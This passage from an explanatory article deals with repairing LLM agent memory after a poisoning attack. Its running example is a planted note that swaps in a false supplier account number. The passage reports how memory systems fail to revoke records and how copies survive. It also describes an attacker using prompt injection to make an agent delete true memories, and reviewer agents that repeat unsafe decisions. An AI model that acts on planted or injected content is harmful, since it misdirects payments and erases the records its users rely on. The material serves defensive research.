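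In a second test, the researchers gave each system ordinary text announcing the change of policy and left it to revoke the old record itself. The two tests together revealed three kinds of failure:

- **The system doesn't record the revocation.** Cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both policies in the second test and did not mark the old one as revoked in any of the nine scenarios.
- **The system hides the revocation from the application.** Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios but returned it without the mark, so a developer couldn't filter it out.
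- **The system shows the mark but returns the memory anyway.** This is what happened with Graphiti and with Mem0 when its filter was off.

Shen and colleagues then built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It first withholds any record the system has marked as revoked. Next, when two records about the same subject contradict each other, it withholds the older one. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

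The guard's results were mixed. Where the revocation mark was visible, it did as well as the filter, as expected, since both read the same mark. In the second test, the guard cut unsafe actions on the two Mem0 configurations to zero, while the filter left 5 and 24 in 810 trials. On Zep, the guard reduced them only from 364 to 315, because Zep had split policies into several records and revoked only some of them. On Cognee and Graphiti, the agents did slightly worse with the guard than without it. Across all the systems in that test, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records.

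The guard's second step could be dangerous after an attack because it treats newer information as correct. In the supplier example, the planted note is newer than the true record of the account ending in 0926. If nobody had marked the note as revoked, the guard would withhold the true number and let the agent use 4471.

Even the filter that had worked perfectly failed when memory also held decisions based on a revoked policy. When an agent had followed such a policy, the researchers saved its decision as a new memory in Graphiti and gave a second agent a related task. The filter removed the old policy but not the decision, which had no revocation mark, just as deleting the supplier note would leave the payment plan in place. With the filter on, 71.6% of the second agents took the unsafe action, and by the third later task the rate was 83.1%. When Graphiti's normal process saved the decisions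 instead, it kept only 22 of 358 as current memories, and the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%.

Asking another agent to check the decision did not help either. A reviewer that used the same memory store, but was not shown the first agent's decision for approval, chose the unsafe action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent had chosen it.

### Soft revocation or hard deletion

A company may still want to keep revoked memories. The planted note shows what the agent treated as true on the day of the payment and where the claim came from. Keeping revoked memories also lets the company restore any that were revoked by mistake. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every version of a memory for auditing and excludes outdated versions from normal retrieval unless they are explicitly requested.

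Soft revocation works only if every program that reads the store skips the marked entries. A new reporting tool that ignores the mark can bring 4471 back. Hard deletion avoids this problem, but it destroys evidence, and a company that deletes the true account number by mistake can't recover it from the store. A sensible compromise would be to copy the removal set to an archive that the agent has no tool to read, then delete it from the live store.

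Neither method stops the agent from learning the false claim again. If the attacker's page is still online, the agent may reread it and save the same note. Hard deletion could make this more likely, because it leaves no record in the store that the claim was false. The company could block the page, or keep a list of retracted claims outside the agent's memory and have the software check new memories against it.

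Ohrimenko warns that a prompt injection could also make an agent with a deletion tool delete memories. An attacker could have the agent delete the true account number before planting a false one, leaving no older record to contradict the false one. Ohrimenko suggests that the system show the user everything it is about to delete and why, then ask for confirmation.

### Where copies survive

For someone who wants a secret erased, every readable copy is a problem. For a planted claim, the copies that matter most are those that can get back into an agent's context window. They can survive in several places:

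- **Search indexes.** Some vector databases mark an embedding as deleted but leave it in the index file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that text can be reconstructed from such embeddings, in about 31 milliseconds each.
- **Chat histories and database files.** In Ohrimenko's tests, Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but mentioned it again later because it was still in the chat history. Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table, as Ameur and colleagues found when they read its code.
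- **Caches and open sessions.** An agent may still have the claim in its context window, in a cached tool result or in an unfinished plan, and could write it back to memory after the deletion.
- **Backups.** Restoring last month's backup also restores the planted note.
- **Other agents.** A second agent may have received the summary in a message or copied it from a shared store into its own memory.
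- **Model weights.** If a company has trained a model on its agent's records, deleting the records doesn't remove what the model learned.

Zhao and colleagues tested the last case with a model that had additional weights trained on records of tool use. Removing the outdated items from the store had almost no effect on what the weights had learned. Retraining the weights alone worked well on them, but 83.4% of the agent's later actions still used outdated information from the uncleaned store. Only cleaning the store and retraining the weights together dealt with both, and even then the weights kept some traces of the outdated information.

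Encryption can make copies of a deleted memory unreadable even if nobody can find them. Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key that the software computes from the keys of all its inputs. Destroying the planted note's key also makes the summary and the payment plan unreadable, including the copies in backups. In their tests, an attacker with every file and all current keys recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none when the keys were linked. The method doesn't affect copies that left the system before the deletion. It also relies on the same derivation edges, so coarse edges make good memories unreadable too.

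### Testing whether the memory is gone

Searching the store for 4471 and finding nothing is weak evidence that the claim is gone. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, propose a stricter standard called verified forgetting. For each deleted item X, the tester draws test queries q from a chosen distribution Q and requires that

Pr(a query q from Q exposes X) ≤ ε

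Here ε is the highest acceptable exposure rate, which the tester has to set before starting. The tester also has to state how many queries the test allows and which parts of the system it covers, such as summaries, indexes and backups. The same queries must be able to expose the claim before the deletion. Otherwise, a clean result may only mean that the queries were bad at finding it.

For the supplier example, Q might include requests to pay an invoice, draft a remittance email and list supplier details. If 300 independent queries never produced 4471, the tester could be 95% confident that the exposure rate for queries of this kind was below about 1%. Verified forgetting therefore sets a measured limit on exposure but doesn't prove that no copy exists. The limit wouldn't apply to kinds of request the tester hadn't thought of, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such findings hold only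 for the queries and access routes tested.

The survey also distinguishes between two tests of deletion. The first is whether normal retrieval still returns the memory, and the second is whether any remaining traces would reveal the claim to a reader who received them directly. A system could pass the first test and fail the second, and a change to the retrieval settings might then bring the claim back. Restoring a backup might also bring it back, so it is useful to test again after a restore. Lin and colleagues require a system that returns to an earlier state to reapply every deletion made after that state was saved.

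A fair comparison of repair methods must give each one the same damaged memory store. *MemSecBench* (2026) does this by starting its repair tests from the state of the memory just after a successful poisoning.

### Undoing what the agent did

The agent may also have changed files, calendar entries and database records because of the planted note. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes a 2010 system for a similar problem, repairing a computer after an attacker has broken in. The system, Retro, records which actions affected which files and programs during normal operation. To undo an attack, it reverses the attacker's direct changes, then reruns the legitimate actions that those changes had influenced. The user keeps work done since the attack, which restoring an old backup would lose.

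Later systems extended the idea. Course notes from the University of Washington list Warp (2011) as an example of replaying past activity with different code, which lets an administrator fix a security flaw and work out what would have happened if the fix had always been there. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, adapts Retro's method to attacks that spread between machines, a problem close to that of agents that share memories.

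For an agent, the equivalent would be to remove the planted note and rerun only the sessions that had used it. Lin and colleagues describe a method that restores the agent to a clean point and replays the rest, but it assumes that the run is repeatable, which language models do not guarantee. Like the search for the planted memory, the rerun must not use real payment tools. If the original session had paid three suppliers and only one payment was wrong, a rerun with real tools would pay the other two again.

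Selective re-execution can correct only what the company controls. The £2,400 is now in someone else's account, and deleting a sent email from the company's server doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox or memory. The company must instead compensate, which means taking a new action to make up for the old one. The University of Washington notes give the examples of cancelling orders after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach. Here the company would ask its bank to recall the payment, pay the supplier from its own funds if the recall failed, and write to anyone who had received the false number. If the derivation graph includes actions as well as memories, the same search also produces a list of payments and messages to follow up.

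### Letting memories expire

Deletion starts only after someone has identified a planted memory. An expiry date limits the harm from those that nobody has found. The expected number of harmful uses is

relevant requests per day × days in the store × retrieval rate × use rate

As an invented example, suppose the agent receives 0.2 relevant requests a day, or one every five days. It retrieves the planted memory for 90% of them and acts on it in 60% of those cases. With an expiry of 30 days, the expected number of harmful uses is

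0.2 × 30 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 3.2

If someone deletes the memory on day 5, the number falls to

0.2 × 5 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5

If harmful uses happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is about 96% over 30 days and 42% over five days. Even a quick deletion may therefore fail to prevent the first wrong payment.

In the supplier example, the note was three weeks old when the agent used it, so a 14-day expiry would have prevented the payment. It would also have made the agent forget the supplier's genuine delivery terms from the same page. A company could limit this loss by setting short expiry periods for memories from untrusted sources, and longer ones or none for what the user said directly.

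The expiry date has to carry over to derived memories in the same way as an untrusted label:

expiry(m) = min { expiry(x) : x is an input to m }

Without this rule, a weekly summary with its own 30-day limit would copy 4471 from the previous summary before that one expired, and the number would stay in the store indefinitely. The agent could also save the claim again each time it visited the attacker's page, so the software would need to keep the original date when the same source repeats a claim. No practical expiry date would help if the supplier's invoice arrived the day after the agent first read the page.
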